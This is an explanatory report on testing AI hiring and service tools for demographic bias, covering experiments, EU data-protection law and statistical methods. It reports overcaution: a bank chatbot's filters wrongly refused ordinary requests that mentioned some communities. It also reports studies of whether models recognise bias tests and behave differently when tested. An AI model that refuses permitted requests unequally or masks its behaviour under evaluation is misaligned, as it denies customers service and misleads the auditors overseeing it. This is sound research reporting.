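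Five of the six models gave women a significantly higher probability of a favourable answer than men. The average differences were small, at most 1.5 percentage points. Changing the person described from a man to a woman altered between 34 and 110 of each model's 3,150 decisions, or roughly 1% to 3.5%, mostly in the woman's favour. In two models, age affected the probabilities more than gender did, and older people were less likely to get a favourable answer.

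A small difference in probability can become a large difference in decisions. If a model gives every woman a 51% chance of being suitable and every equally qualified man 49%, software that accepts everyone above 50% will accept all the women and none of the men. Similarly, for the phrases that gave no clue to the child's gender, Cloudflare's model gave "girl" an average probability of 59% against "boy", but "girl" made up 89% of the answers that were one or the other.

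Makers of these models recommend acting only on confident answers. Havinga tried this on ambiguous BBQ questions about gender, keeping only answers with a probability of at least two thirds. This removed most of the answers that named a person. The number of stereotyped answers fell, but their share rose from 76% to 85% for IBM's model and from 81% to 100% for Perplexity's, although only 16 of Perplexity's answers were left.

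### What hiring experiments have found

The direction of the bias that hiring tests find in language models has changed since the first chatbots. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real US job postings, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name, and asked whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, invited only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. This gap of 2.1 percentage points is slightly larger than the 1.6 points in a field experiment with large US employers.

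None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white applicants. Nine significantly favoured Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of these results were no longer significant after correcting for the testing of 14 models. Most newer models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. The evidence for a reversal is weaker than one would expect from the number of pairs, because GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023. A gap in favour of women or Black applicants is still a problem, since discrimination law also protects men and white people.

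A model that passes a simple test may fail a more realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first tested models with short prompts that told them not to discriminate, and found little bias. They then kept those instructions but added details such as the employer's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when asked for a yes or no answer.

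Asking those three models to reason in writing before deciding removed the gap. It returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For this test, they replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Employers usually want only the best few applicants, so this condition may matter a great deal in practice.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender. The model never mentioned either in its written reasoning, so a recruiter who read its explanations for individual decisions would probably not notice the bias. Removing names from CVs was not enough to prevent bias, because models also favoured candidates whose CVs mentioned a historically Black college.

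More recent models look better, at least in simple tests. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two openly available ones (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated cases from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four cases at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In the yes-or-no hiring task, Black and white applicants' chances differed by about 0.2 percentage points.

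But this study does not refute Karvonen and Marks, because its short prompts left out the company descriptions and demands for the top 10% of candidates that produced the large gaps in 2025. It also used only 12 basic profiles in each area and could not exclude small effects. The evidence so far suggests that leading models show little bias by race or gender in simple hiring tests in English. It is much less clear how they behave when given a particular employer's instructions.

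The order of the candidates deserves as much attention as their names. Vohra and Ravikiran found that candidates listed first gained about a tenth of a place in the rankings, an effect at least comparable to any demographic difference in the same task. An employer that lists applicants alphabetically would give a small advantage every time to applicants whose surnames come early in the alphabet, but it can avoid this by shuffling the list.

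### How the question changes the result

A model can favour a group in one task and disadvantage it in another. In a 2024 experiment by Nghiem and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B favoured candidates with female names when choosing between applicants, but suggested lower salaries for women than for equally qualified men. An employer that tested only the choice of candidates would have missed the difference in suggested salaries.

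*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) also found a pay gap. The researchers made 12 versions of 2,484 CVs and submitted them to five mostly older models, including GPT-4o-mini. Each model acted in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male version.

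At least part of this gap came from the descriptions in the CVs, because the male CVs also contained words such as "decisive" and the female ones contained words such as "empathetic". When the researchers gave 300 CVs the same descriptions in both versions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the pay estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. The effect of the descriptions matters in practice if men and women describe themselves differently in applications.

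The format of a task may also affect the result. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave 14 models requests for financial help. The models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some groups when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and triage and did not find it. A tester should use the format the deployer will use, and not assume that a result for ratings also holds for rankings.

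### Comparing free-text answers

When the output is a summary or a letter, testers first have to turn it into something they can compare. They can count particular kinds of words, measure how much two lists overlap, or ask people or another model to grade the texts.

Word counts are easy to compute but also easy to misread. Keita and colleagues found that models used more words for warmth and fewer for assertiveness when recommending the female candidates. But the models had largely repeated the descriptions in the CVs, and most of the difference disappeared when the researchers excluded words that were already there.

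Testers can measure the overlap between two lists of suggested jobs by dividing the number of jobs on both lists by the number of different jobs across the two. For the top five suggestions from GPT-4o-mini, the average overlap between male and female versions of the same CV was 0.37, which corresponds to two or three jobs in common. A model may also suggest different jobs when it receives the same CV twice, so testers need to measure that variation before they attribute the difference to gender. They also need to look at which jobs changed, since replacing "sales assistant" with "shop assistant" matters less than replacing "manager" with "assistant". Keita and colleagues found only a slight tendency to suggest more managerial jobs to men.

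Summaries should be tested separately because officials may rely on them instead of reading the whole file. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025), a study with the Dutch benefits agency UWV, therefore examined summaries as well as decisions. A tester could give a model two versions of a claim that differ only in the claimant's background and check whether both summaries include the same medical facts, since even a polite and accurate summary can omit a fact that would have won the claim.

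Another language model can grade thousands of texts quickly, but it can be biased too. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini graded answers in 23 languages and was most lenient with languages such as Hindi and Hebrew and strictest with those such as English. With the same pass mark for all languages, the gap in acceptance rates reached 19.6 percentage points. A bank that used such a grader to compare its chatbot's service in different languages might measure the grader's bias instead of the chatbot's. People who speak each language should check a sample of the grades, ideally without knowing which group of customers each answer was for.

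### Testing the whole product

A chatbot usually combines a model with standing instructions from the deployer, filters that block some requests or answers, and often the deployer's own documents. Tests of the model alone do not cover these additions. Anthropic, for example, ran BBQ without any standing instructions.

*MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Berry, a customer chatbot at the Luxembourg bank BIL. The testers started with seven demographic categories, such as country of origin. After a workshop with customer service staff and further work on the requirements, they had eleven, each divided into communities such as young and elderly people. The staff then wrote more than 100 test requests in English, French and German, based on how customers use the service.

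The testing software could not process Berry's answers at first, so the researchers adapted and calibrated it. They then ran thousands of tests and wrote a report on each category. They found no openly discriminatory answers, which they attributed to the filters. But the filters treated customers unequally: they rejected as inappropriate some requests that mentioned particular communities, while allowing equivalent requests about other communities.

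A chatbot that refuses to answer a customer's ordinary question about credit gives that customer worse service, but a test that looks only for offensive answers would count the refusal as a success. BIL decided to reduce these wrongful refusals while keeping the filters. Buscemi and colleagues do not say how often the refusals occurred or which communities they affected, so readers cannot judge how serious the problem was. Testers can measure it by submitting pairs of requests that differ only in the community mentioned and applying McNemar's test to the refusals.

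### Do benchmark scores predict decisions?

Havinga's results make it possible to compare stereotype scores with decisions in the same models:

| Model | Names a person in ambiguous gender questions | Share of those answers that fit the stereotype | Favours women in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeSafe Jev | 0% | – | Yes |
| Perplexity | 8% | 81% | Yes |
| Palmer | 13% | 59% | Yes |
| Liquid AI | 22% | 72% | No significant difference |
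| Cloudflare | 33% | 76% | Yes |
| IBM | 61% | 76% | Yes |

Jev had a perfect record on the ambiguous questions but still favoured women in decisions. Liquid AI's model often gave stereotyped answers but showed no significant gender gap in decisions. Six models are too few to prove that BBQ scores and decision bias are unrelated, but a good BBQ score does not guarantee equal decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) also argues against inferring biased decisions from the status a model associates with a group. Benchmarks are still useful for finding stereotypes that could appear in a chatbot's answers, because such stereotypes can be harmful even when nobody makes a decision.

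### What a name tells a model

Keita and colleagues point out that a name can suggest a person's education, income and citizenship as well as their ethnicity. If a model gives lower scores to distinctively Black names, it may be reacting partly to assumed poverty. Similarly, the title "Mrs" indicates marital status as well as gender. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by choosing names whose bearers have similar levels of education, or by stating each applicant's background in the file.

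The explanation may make little difference to a rejected applicant. A model that penalises names associated with poverty can still disadvantage an ethnic group, which may be indirect discrimination. A gap in how a model treats different names is therefore worth correcting even if its exact cause is unknown.

Finding no gap between names is weaker evidence than finding one. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used 14.8 million prompts to compare four ways of indicating a user's race: names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements. It tested three models on advice about health, pay and the law. Names and earlier conversations mostly produced little or no average difference between Black and white users, while dialect and explicit statements often did produce one. In GPT-5.2's legal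 advice, even the direction of the difference depended on how race was indicated.

Tests in Europe may need to cover dialect as well. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) describes a test in which a model is given texts by two invented writers, one in dialect and one in standard German. The model then chooses, for instance, which writer should apply for a job as a farmworker and which as a psychiatrist. A test that changed only the names on CVs would miss bias against dialect speakers.

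### Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

Four applications that differ only in the name look like a bias test, so a model may respond more carefully than it would in ordinary use. Lukk's results fit this explanation. When models divided $10,000 between applicants whose requests differed only in the name, the average difference by race was $36. The difference was $121 when the requests also differed in content, which disguised the test.

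Vohra and Ravikiran tested the explanation more directly. They asked models to say in their own words what each test was for. The models called obvious tests fairness or bias tests 89% of the time, compared with 2% for disguised tests. The models also ranked all four candidates equally in every obvious test, but they did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. They may therefore have ranked the candidates equally because their qualifications were identical, not to hide a preference.

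The models' answers about the purpose of a test also depended on how the researchers asked. When "fairness test" was one of several options, models chose it for 70% of the disguised tests, but also for 74% of similar tests that contained no demographic contrast. Current models can clearly recognise obvious tests, but it is still uncertain whether this makes them hide bias in hiring.

Testers can avoid much of the problem by giving the model applications of different quality, as an employer would, and rotating the names between them. Over many rounds, each group's names appear equally often on strong and weak applications, so a consistent difference in ranking must come from the names. This takes more applications than an obvious test, but the results are more likely to hold in real use.

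### What a deployer must test itself

Published results can help a deployer rule out a poor model, but they cannot show how the model will behave with the deployer's own instructions, filters and cut-offs. In Havinga's study, IBM's model named a person in 61% of ambiguous gender questions when it used its decision interface and in 9% when it answered in text. The supermarket chain should therefore test the exact set-up it plans to use, with its own job descriptions and the number of applicants it intends to invite.

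The chain also needs to know which version of the model it is using. Customers who had asked TypeSafe for the latest version of Jev received a new one without changing their software. When guessing the writer's gender from phrases that gave no clue to it, the old version answered "non-binary" 66% of the time and the new one 47%. The chain should stay on one version if the provider allows it, and repeat the test before switching to another.

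A hiring test has to cover the people who will apply. Most of the hiring experiments concern race and gender in the United States and use English. A Dutch employer would need Dutch CVs with, for example, Turkish and Moroccan names, and would also have to test for age and disability bias. In a 2024 experiment by Glazko and colleagues, GPT-4 ranked a CV lower when disability-related awards were added, although an award should normally help.

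A bias test needs more than one wording and more than one run. For each workplace topic, *BiasLab* (2026) used two opposite wordings, 12 languages and 30 repetitions, which produced 720 answers per model. Using opposite wordings can show whether a model tends to agree with any statement it is given. The bias had the same direction in every language, though its strength varied. A small employer could use fewer repetitions, as long as it varies the wording and keeps every result, including the unfavourable ones.

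The chain can check that its test works by adding a known bias to the results, such as changing some of one group's passes to failures, and seeing whether the test detects the gap. When Vohra and Ravikiran did something similar with rankings, they reliably detected differences of a quarter of a place or more, but not the smallest differences they had added. If the chain's test cannot detect a gap of five percentage points, it needs more CVs before anyone concludes the model is fair.

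## How can bias be tested without data on ethnicity, religion or health?

Paired tests work without data on real people's ethnicity, but they miss most indirect discrimination. An organisation has to know which group each real applicant belongs to in order to find indirect discrimination. An employment company described this paradox to FRA.

Other interviewees had the same difficulty. A deployer in the migration field said it would need complete information, including sensitive attributes, to check its system fully for unjustified bias. Some interviewees working in public benefits had no such data, and others did not know how to handle it. Some organisations also protect privacy by anonymising their training data or replacing it with synthetic (artificial) data, which can remove the information needed to test for bias.

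### Which data the law restricts

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits organisations from processing special category data. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) explains that the prohibition covers four of the six characteristics in the EU's main equality directives.

| Characteristic | Special category data? | Does an employer usually know it about applicants? |
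|---|---|---|
| Sex | No | Usually |
| Age | No | Often, from dates on the CV |
| Ethnic origin | Yes | Rarely |
| Religion or belief | Yes | Rarely |
| Disability | Yes, as health data | Only if the applicant mentions it |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Almost never |

Despite the ban, the supermarket chain can compare results for men and women, or for older and younger applicants. It needs only the ordinary legal basis required for any use of personal data.

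The ban still applies when a tester guesses a characteristic. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data from which someone can deduce a person's sexual orientation, such as a partner's name, count as special category data. A tester who guesses applicants' ethnicity from their surnames should assume that the guesses count too.

The AI Act is stricter about inferring personal traits from faces and voices. The Act, as compiled by Osborne Clarke, bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, religious belief or sexual orientation. The ban exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets, so a provider could probably label a set of test images to check that it is balanced. Using such a system to classify each applicant in a video interview would be much harder to defend.

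### What Article 4a allows

Organisations may process special category data with a person's explicit consent, but the person must be free to refuse. According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, consent is unlikely to be free when one side has power over the other (cited in *Co-designing for Compliance*, 2026). A jobseeker, for example, may well fear that they won't get the job if they refuse.

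Article 4a of the AI Act offers another route. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) introduced it on 27 July 2026 to replace the narrower Article 10(5). Providers of high-risk systems can already use Article 4a to prepare for the testing duties that start in December 2027.

Article 10(5) allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data to test for bias. Article 4a keeps that permission and extends it to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. Van Bekkum gives the example of the dating app Breeze, which the Dutch equality body told in 2023 to change its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Dating apps are not on the high-risk list, so Article 10(5) did not allow the developer to process ethnicity data for this purpose, but Article 4a can allow it.

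Article 4a states that, for everyone except providers of high-risk systems, the permission creates no obligation to look for bias. Any use of personal data also needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, and having no obligation to test limits the options. Van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible basis for providers of high-risk systems, since the AI Act obliges them to look for bias. A supermarket chain that tests voluntarily cannot cite such an obligation and would probably have to rely on its legitimate interest in preventing discrimination, which means informing applicants and letting them object. If many object, the remaining data may no longer represent the applicants. A benefits office generally cannot rely on legitimate interest for its official work, so it would need to tie the test to a task that the law gives it.

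Anyone who uses Article 4a may process the data only as far as is "strictly necessary". Van Bekkum interprets this phrase through the Court of Justice's case law, under which a measure fails if a less intrusive one would also achieve its aim. The chain therefore has to say which bias it is looking for and use no more data than it needs. But the sample must be large enough to reveal the bias. Recording the ethnicity of only 50 applicants would usually intrude on their privacy without doing so. The chain can justify its sample size by writing down the smallest gap it wants to detect and calculating how many people it needs to detect it.

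Article 4a also sets six conditions, which repeat those in Article 10(5) almost word for word.

| Condition | What the supermarket chain could do |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Run a paired test first and record what it cannot detect |
| (b) Technical limits on re-use, up-to-date security and pseudonymisation | Replace names with codes and keep the file out of the recruitment system |
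| (c) Strict access controls, documentation and confidentiality | Let two named analysts open the file and log each access |
| (d) No transmission, transfer or access by other parties | Keep the individual records inside the company |
| (e) Deletion once the bias has gone or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Set a deletion date in advance and keep only group totals |
| (f) Records of why the processing was strictly necessary and other data would not do | Write down the reasons before collecting anything |

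*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the older version of these conditions into a checklist. One of its questions is whether a log records who used the data, when and for what purpose.

Condition (e) suits a single test better than regular monitoring. If the chain deletes the data as soon as it changes the cut-off score, it cannot check whether the change worked. A sensible reading is that the chain has not corrected the bias until a second test confirms it. The chain would probably have to collect new data for next year's test.

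Article 4a also leaves a gap in the permission for providers. Van Bekkum read Article 10(5) as covering only biases in the data used to develop a system, not those that come from the model or from how customers use the system. Article 4a keeps the link to development data for providers of high-risk systems but not for anyone else. Read literally, it gives the narrowest permission to the organisations with the heaviest testing duty. A provider can partly avoid the problem by running its system on a test dataset and comparing the outputs for each group.

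### Who counts as another party?

Condition (d) is the hardest to apply, because a bias test often involves more than one organisation. The Act does not define "other parties". If the phrase means everyone outside the organisation that holds the data, an independent auditor is not allowed to see the applicants' ethnicity. Under the recruitment checklist, providers should also make sure that cloud storage and testing environments allow no external access. On a looser reading, a cloud company or contractor that works only on the chain's instructions is not another party. This reading fits ordinary data protection practice, but it helps an independent auditor less, because the auditor should not take instructions from the chain.

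An auditor could write the analysis for a cautious chain, which would run it on its own computers and hand over only group totals. The auditor would then have to trust that the chain had used the right file. One safeguard is to add invented applicants with known results and check that they change the totals as expected.

The ban applies only when an organisation relies on Article 4a. A provider could instead recruit volunteers who are not applying for a job and can refuse without losing anything. If they explicitly consent to an outside audit, the auditor can see their data. But volunteers may differ from real applicants, so this method works better for checking a speech recognition tool than for estimating an employer's selection rates.

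Providers have a related problem when their customers hold the data. *Co-designing for Compliance* notes that the AI Act calls for providers to monitor their products after sale, partly with data from deployers. But a customer that has collected applicants' ethnicity under Article 4a is not allowed to pass it on to the provider. It can send totals for each group if the groups are large enough to hide individuals, but a small customer's groups may be too small.

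Multi-party computation may solve this problem. It lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. Suppose a tool has selected 12 people from group B at one employer, 7 at a second and 20 at a third. The first employer splits 12 into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, such as 85, −40 and −33, and sends one to each of three computers run by different organisations. The other employers do the same with their figures. Each computer adds up the numbers it receives, which do not reveal any employer's figure on their own. Adding the three sums gives the total, 39.

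This simple version only adds up totals. Combining scores held by a provider with ethnicity data held by an employer requires more complex calculations based on the same principle. *Co-designing for Compliance* proposes this approach to address a limitation of the AI Act's exception. The legal question is whether a number that reveals nothing by itself still counts as special category data. If it does, sending it breaches condition (d).

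### The dispute over the wider permission

The European Commission proposed the wider permission in November 2025. According to a document from the Council of the EU, the aim was to make it easier to comply with data protection law while looking for bias. The preamble to the final regulation adds that deployers and systems outside the high-risk list can also cause harmful bias. Its example is a tool that assesses applications for public permits or licences.

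The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, supported the extension in principle in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They reasoned that undetected bias may harm far more people than the test puts at risk. They also accepted that no list can include every system that might do serious harm. But outside high-risk systems, they wanted to allow the use of such data only where the possible harm from bias is serious enough to justify it.

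The privacy authorities also objected that the Commission had weakened the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for providers of high-risk systems, and to "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else. Lawmakers restored "strictly necessary" for both groups and added the example of permits and licences after the authorities had asked for examples. They limited the permission to biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, but did not add a separate threshold of seriousness. Leaving out that threshold may make little practical difference, since a privacy authority can treat a trivial bias as a poor reason to collect data on religion.

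Digital rights groups still opposed the result. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position with Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and others, warns that the article could make it normal to use highly sensitive data in AI development. EDRi also doubts that pseudonymisation protects people, because AI tools can identify individuals in supposedly protected datasets. This is a serious concern for CVs, since a list of someone's schools and employers may identify them even if a code has replaced their name.

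EDRi's other main concern is that authorities may find it harder to discover whether developers misuse the data when their systems are outside the high-risk list, because most of the AI Act's requirements don't apply to those systems. The EDPB and EDPS note that privacy authorities can supervise all processing under Article 4a, and these authorities can ask for the records required by condition (f). But some of them are short of resources, so this only partly addresses the concern.

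The case for the wider permission is stronger, because under the old rule, a developer like Breeze was responsible for a bias it could not lawfully measure. But EDRi's objections are good reasons to collect the data only after other methods have failed, as condition (a) requires.

### The law in the United Kingdom and the United States

UK law makes equality monitoring easier. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, organisations may process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation without consent to check whether different groups receive equal opportunity or treatment. They may not use the data for decisions about a particular person, and they must stop using a person's data if that person objects in writing. This permission has no equivalent of condition (d), so a British employer can involve an outside auditor under the ordinary data protection rules.

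British public bodies also have a duty to consider equality in their work. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty because it had never checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex.

The United States has no general ban like the GDPR's, and the rules depend on the field. Many employers ask applicants for their race and sex on a voluntary form, which they keep separate from the application, but employers generally may not ask about disabilities before making a job offer. Mortgage lenders must collect data on race, ethnicity and sex. For most other consumer loans, lenders generally may not ask about race, except for certain tests of their own compliance. Regulators and lenders have therefore often estimated borrowers' race from names and addresses.

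New York City does not accept estimates of applicants' race or sex in the audits it requires for hiring tools. Auditors must leave out applicants whose race or sex is unknown and report how many there were. This avoids errors from guessing, but if most applicants do not disclose either, the audit will cover only a minority of them.

### Asking people

A voluntary survey is the most direct way to collect the missing data. An expert told FRA that companies cannot force people to disclose sensitive information, so some will not answer. Those who answer can differ greatly from those who do not, which can make the results unrepresentative.

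Suppose the chain's tool selects 60 of 200 applicants from group B (30%) and 400 of 800 others (50%). The chain surveys everyone after telling them the result. In both groups, 80% of the successful applicants reply. Among rejected applicants, 40% of the others reply but only 20% of group B do, perhaps because they suspect discrimination and no longer trust the employer. The chain receives 76 replies from group B, 48 of them from successful applicants, and 480 from the others, 320 of them from successful applicants. It will therefore calculate selection rates of 63.2% for group B and 66.7% for the others, a gap of 3.5 percentage points when the true gap is 20.

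The chain can prevent this by asking when people apply, before anyone knows the result. It should also explain that recruiters will not see the answers. It can then compare the selection rates of people who answered and people who did not, which requires no sensitive data. A large difference suggests that the survey results may be misleading.

The survey's categories also matter. Van Bekkum notes that scholars disagree about whether people should describe their own ethnicity or researchers should use fixed criteria. Self-description respects how people see themselves, but a recruiter who discriminates reacts to how they perceive the applicant, so someone who considers herself simply Dutch may lose an interview because of her Turkish surname.

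### Third parties and official statistics

An employer can test for bias without holding the sensitive data itself. A trusted third party, such as a research institute, could survey applicants about their ethnicity, religion or health and give each one a code. The employer would send the third party only a list of codes and results, and results alone are not normally special category data. The third party would then return a table of selection rates for each group. It must leave out very small groups, because a table with one Buddhist applicant would reveal what happened to that person. It also needs its own legal basis for holding the sensitive data.

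National statistics offices can help test for bias where they already have information on people's origins. Van Bekkum illustrates the need for such data with a simplified version of a real Dutch case. The agency that pays student grants looked for students who falsely claimed to live away from their parents. Its system scored students by type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. The agency had no ethnicity data, so it could not check whether these factors acted as proxies for ethnicity. The first audit therefore tested for bias against other groups. Statistics Netherlands later supplied totals by migration background, which showed that the agency had selected students with a non-European background for checks more often.

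The statistics office had to link its own records to the students concerned because, as van Bekkum explains, published figures for everyone in a postcode may not describe the students there who receive grants. Few private employers could arrange this. In many countries the statistics office has no record of ethnicity, and almost no statistics office could supply data on individuals' sexual orientation.

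### Artificial data and searches for unknown groups

Condition (a) requires organisations to consider synthetic data first, but developers usually create realistic synthetic records by training a model on a smaller set of real ones. Van Bekkum therefore thinks a provider may need the exception to make the synthetic data.

A test on synthetic data can also miss a bias that the data do not reproduce. If women in the real data have more career gaps than men but the synthetic CVs give both the same number, a tool that penalises gaps will appear to treat women and men equally. Synthetic data are more useful for letting outsiders try out a test than for proving a system is fair.

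Another method uses software to group people by their recorded features, without defining the groups in advance, and then searches for groups in which the system makes unusually many errors. It might find that a fraud model wrongly flags many vocational students who live near their parents. Someone then has to find out who these students are. According to Van Bekkum, testing groups that the law does not protect may give a first impression, but it cannot replace sensitive data for determining whether a system disadvantages a particular ethnic group.

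### Guessing from names and addresses

Testers in the United States often estimate an applicant's race from their surname and address. This is fairly easy because the US Census Bureau publishes figures on the racial composition of common surnames and of neighbourhoods.

Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname belong to group B, and members of group B are three times as likely as other people to live in the applicant's postcode. Of 1,000 people with that surname, 300 belong to group B and 700 do not. If 3% of group B and 1% of the others live in the postcode, it will contain 9 people from group B with that surname and 7 others. The chance that the applicant belongs to group B is therefore 9 ÷ 16, or 56%. As a formula, this is

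(0.30 × 3) ÷ (0.30 × 3 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.56

The calculation assumes that, within each group, people with this surname are as likely as anyone else to live in the postcode. It will be wrong if, for instance, one extended family has settled there.

Such estimates can be quite accurate on average. Elliott and colleagues (2009) compared estimates from a method of this kind with the race and ethnicity that 1.9 million members of a US health plan had reported. When comparing a random person from a group with a random person outside it, the method gave the first person a higher probability of belonging to the group about 93% of the time. It performed poorly for Native Americans and people of more than one race.

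But ranking people well is easier than classifying them correctly. In a 2014 study for the American Financial Services Association, a lenders' group, Charles River Associates counted people as Black only if the estimated probability that they were Black was at least 80%. This rule identified fewer than a quarter of the Black borrowers in a set of mortgage data. The lenders had an interest in showing that the method was unreliable, because a federal regulator was using it against them. Still, a strict cut-off is bound to miss many people whose surnames are common in several groups.

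### How wrong guesses distort the gap

Suppose the chain labels every applicant with a probability above 50% of belonging to group B as a member of that group. Of the people it labels this way, 56% belong to group B, as do 10% of the rest. The tool actually selects 30% of group B and 50% of everyone else.

| | Real groups | Guessed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Group B selected | 30% | 38.8% |
| Others selected | 50% | 48.0% |
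| Gap in percentage points | 20 | 9.2 |
| Ratio | 0.60 | 0.81 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, but the test based on guesses says that it passes. If the tool treats wrongly labelled people like the rest of their real group, then

measured gap = real gap × (m − k)

where m is the share of people labelled B who really belong to group B, and k is the share among people labelled as others. In this case m − k is 0.46, so the chain can divide the measured gap of 9.2 points by 0.46 to recover the real gap of 20. It first has to know m and k for its own applicants, perhaps from a small survey. Dividing by 0.46 also more than doubles the margin of error. To get the same precision as with real group data, the chain would need nearly five times as many applicants.

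Guesses about ethnicity can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose the tool does not use ethnicity but marks down everyone from one district, where 500 members of group B and 100 other applicants live. Another 500 members of group B and 3,900 others live elsewhere. The tool selects 20% of applicants from the district and 50% of those from elsewhere, so it selects 35% of group B and about 49% of the others, a gap of about 14 points. A tester who assumes that everyone in the district belongs to group B and everyone elsewhere does not will measure a gap of 30 points.

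In this second case, using the probabilities without labelling anyone works better. Five-sixths of the applicants from the district belong to group B, so the tester counts each of them as five-sixths of a member. Doing the same for people from elsewhere, with their lower probability, gives the correct selection rate of 35%. But in the first case this method would understate the gap even more than labelling does, because people with the same probability had different chances of being selected depending on their real group.

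A tester who does not know which case applies can calculate the gap under both assumptions. Elzayn and colleagues (2023) took a similar approach to audits by the US tax authority, which does not record taxpayers' race. They estimated that Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Even the lower end of this wide range is a serious disparity. Guesses can therefore be good enough to compare large groups, but never to make a decision about one person, since 7 of the 16 people in the surname example do not belong to group B.

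### Nationality as a stand-in for ethnicity

The recruitment provider that told FRA it uses nationality to test for ethnic bias is also guessing applicants' ethnicity, and the same formula shows how much its test could miss. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs in the Netherlands, and 200 of them belong to ethnic minorities, including 150 with Dutch nationality. Another 50 applicants are foreign nationals but do not belong to a minority that the tool disadvantages. The tool selects 30% of the minority applicants and 50% of everyone else.

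The tool selects 40% of the 100 foreign applicants, because half of them belong to a minority. Of the 900 Dutch applicants, it selects 420, or 47%. The test shows a gap of about 7 percentage points, when the real gap is 20. The ratio of the two rates is 0.86, so the tool again passes the four-fifths rule.

A gap between nationalities is also hard to interpret, because it may have a cause unrelated to ethnicity, such as the tool giving foreign diplomas lower scores. The Court of Justice held in *Jyske Finance* (2017) that a single criterion cannot determine ethnic origin, and the EU directive on racial equality does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality. A provider that has only nationality data can use a large gap as a reason to investigate. If the gap is small, the provider should run a paired test with minority names before telling customers anything about ethnic bias.

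### Disability and religion

Names and addresses reveal almost nothing about disability. Even an accurate survey would put a blind applicant and an applicant with diabetes in the same group, although a video interview tool may treat them very differently. A provider will learn more by paying people with different disabilities to try the tool and report where it fails. These testers can consent freely because they are not applying for a job.

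Religious bias is only slightly easier to test for. A surname may suggest a Muslim family background, but it cannot show whether the applicant is religious, and it usually also suggests an ethnic origin. A tester can separate religion from ethnicity by keeping the name on an invented CV and changing one line, for example from voluntary work for a mosque to voluntary work for a sports club.

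## Why does finding bias often not lead to fixing it?

An organisation that has the data and a reliable test result still has to change the system or how it is used. A provider can change the training data, the model or the cut-off score. A deployer that bought the system can usually change only the cut-off, the information it enters and what its staff do with the results. Every correction has a drawback, and the law limits how far a correction may take a person's group into account.

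| Correction | Who can make it | Main cost | Use of group membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect better data | Provider, often with deployers' help | Time and money | To see who is missing |
| Reweight the data | Provider | May erase real differences | In training |
| Predict something else | Provider | Needs a record of the new target | None |
| Remove proxies | Provider; a deployer can sometimes leave fields empty | Some useful information | To find the proxies |
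| Add a fairness constraint | Provider | Some accuracy on the training labels | In training |
| Move the cut-off for everyone | Both, if the product allows it | More missed cases or more false alarms | None |
| Set a different cut-off for each group | Both, if the product allows it | High legal risk | In each decision |
| Choose another model of similar accuracy | Provider; a deployer can switch products | Building and testing several models | To compare the models |
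| Have people review the results | Mostly the deployer | Staff time | None |
| Withdraw the system or never use it | Both | The system's benefits | None |

### Predicting the right thing

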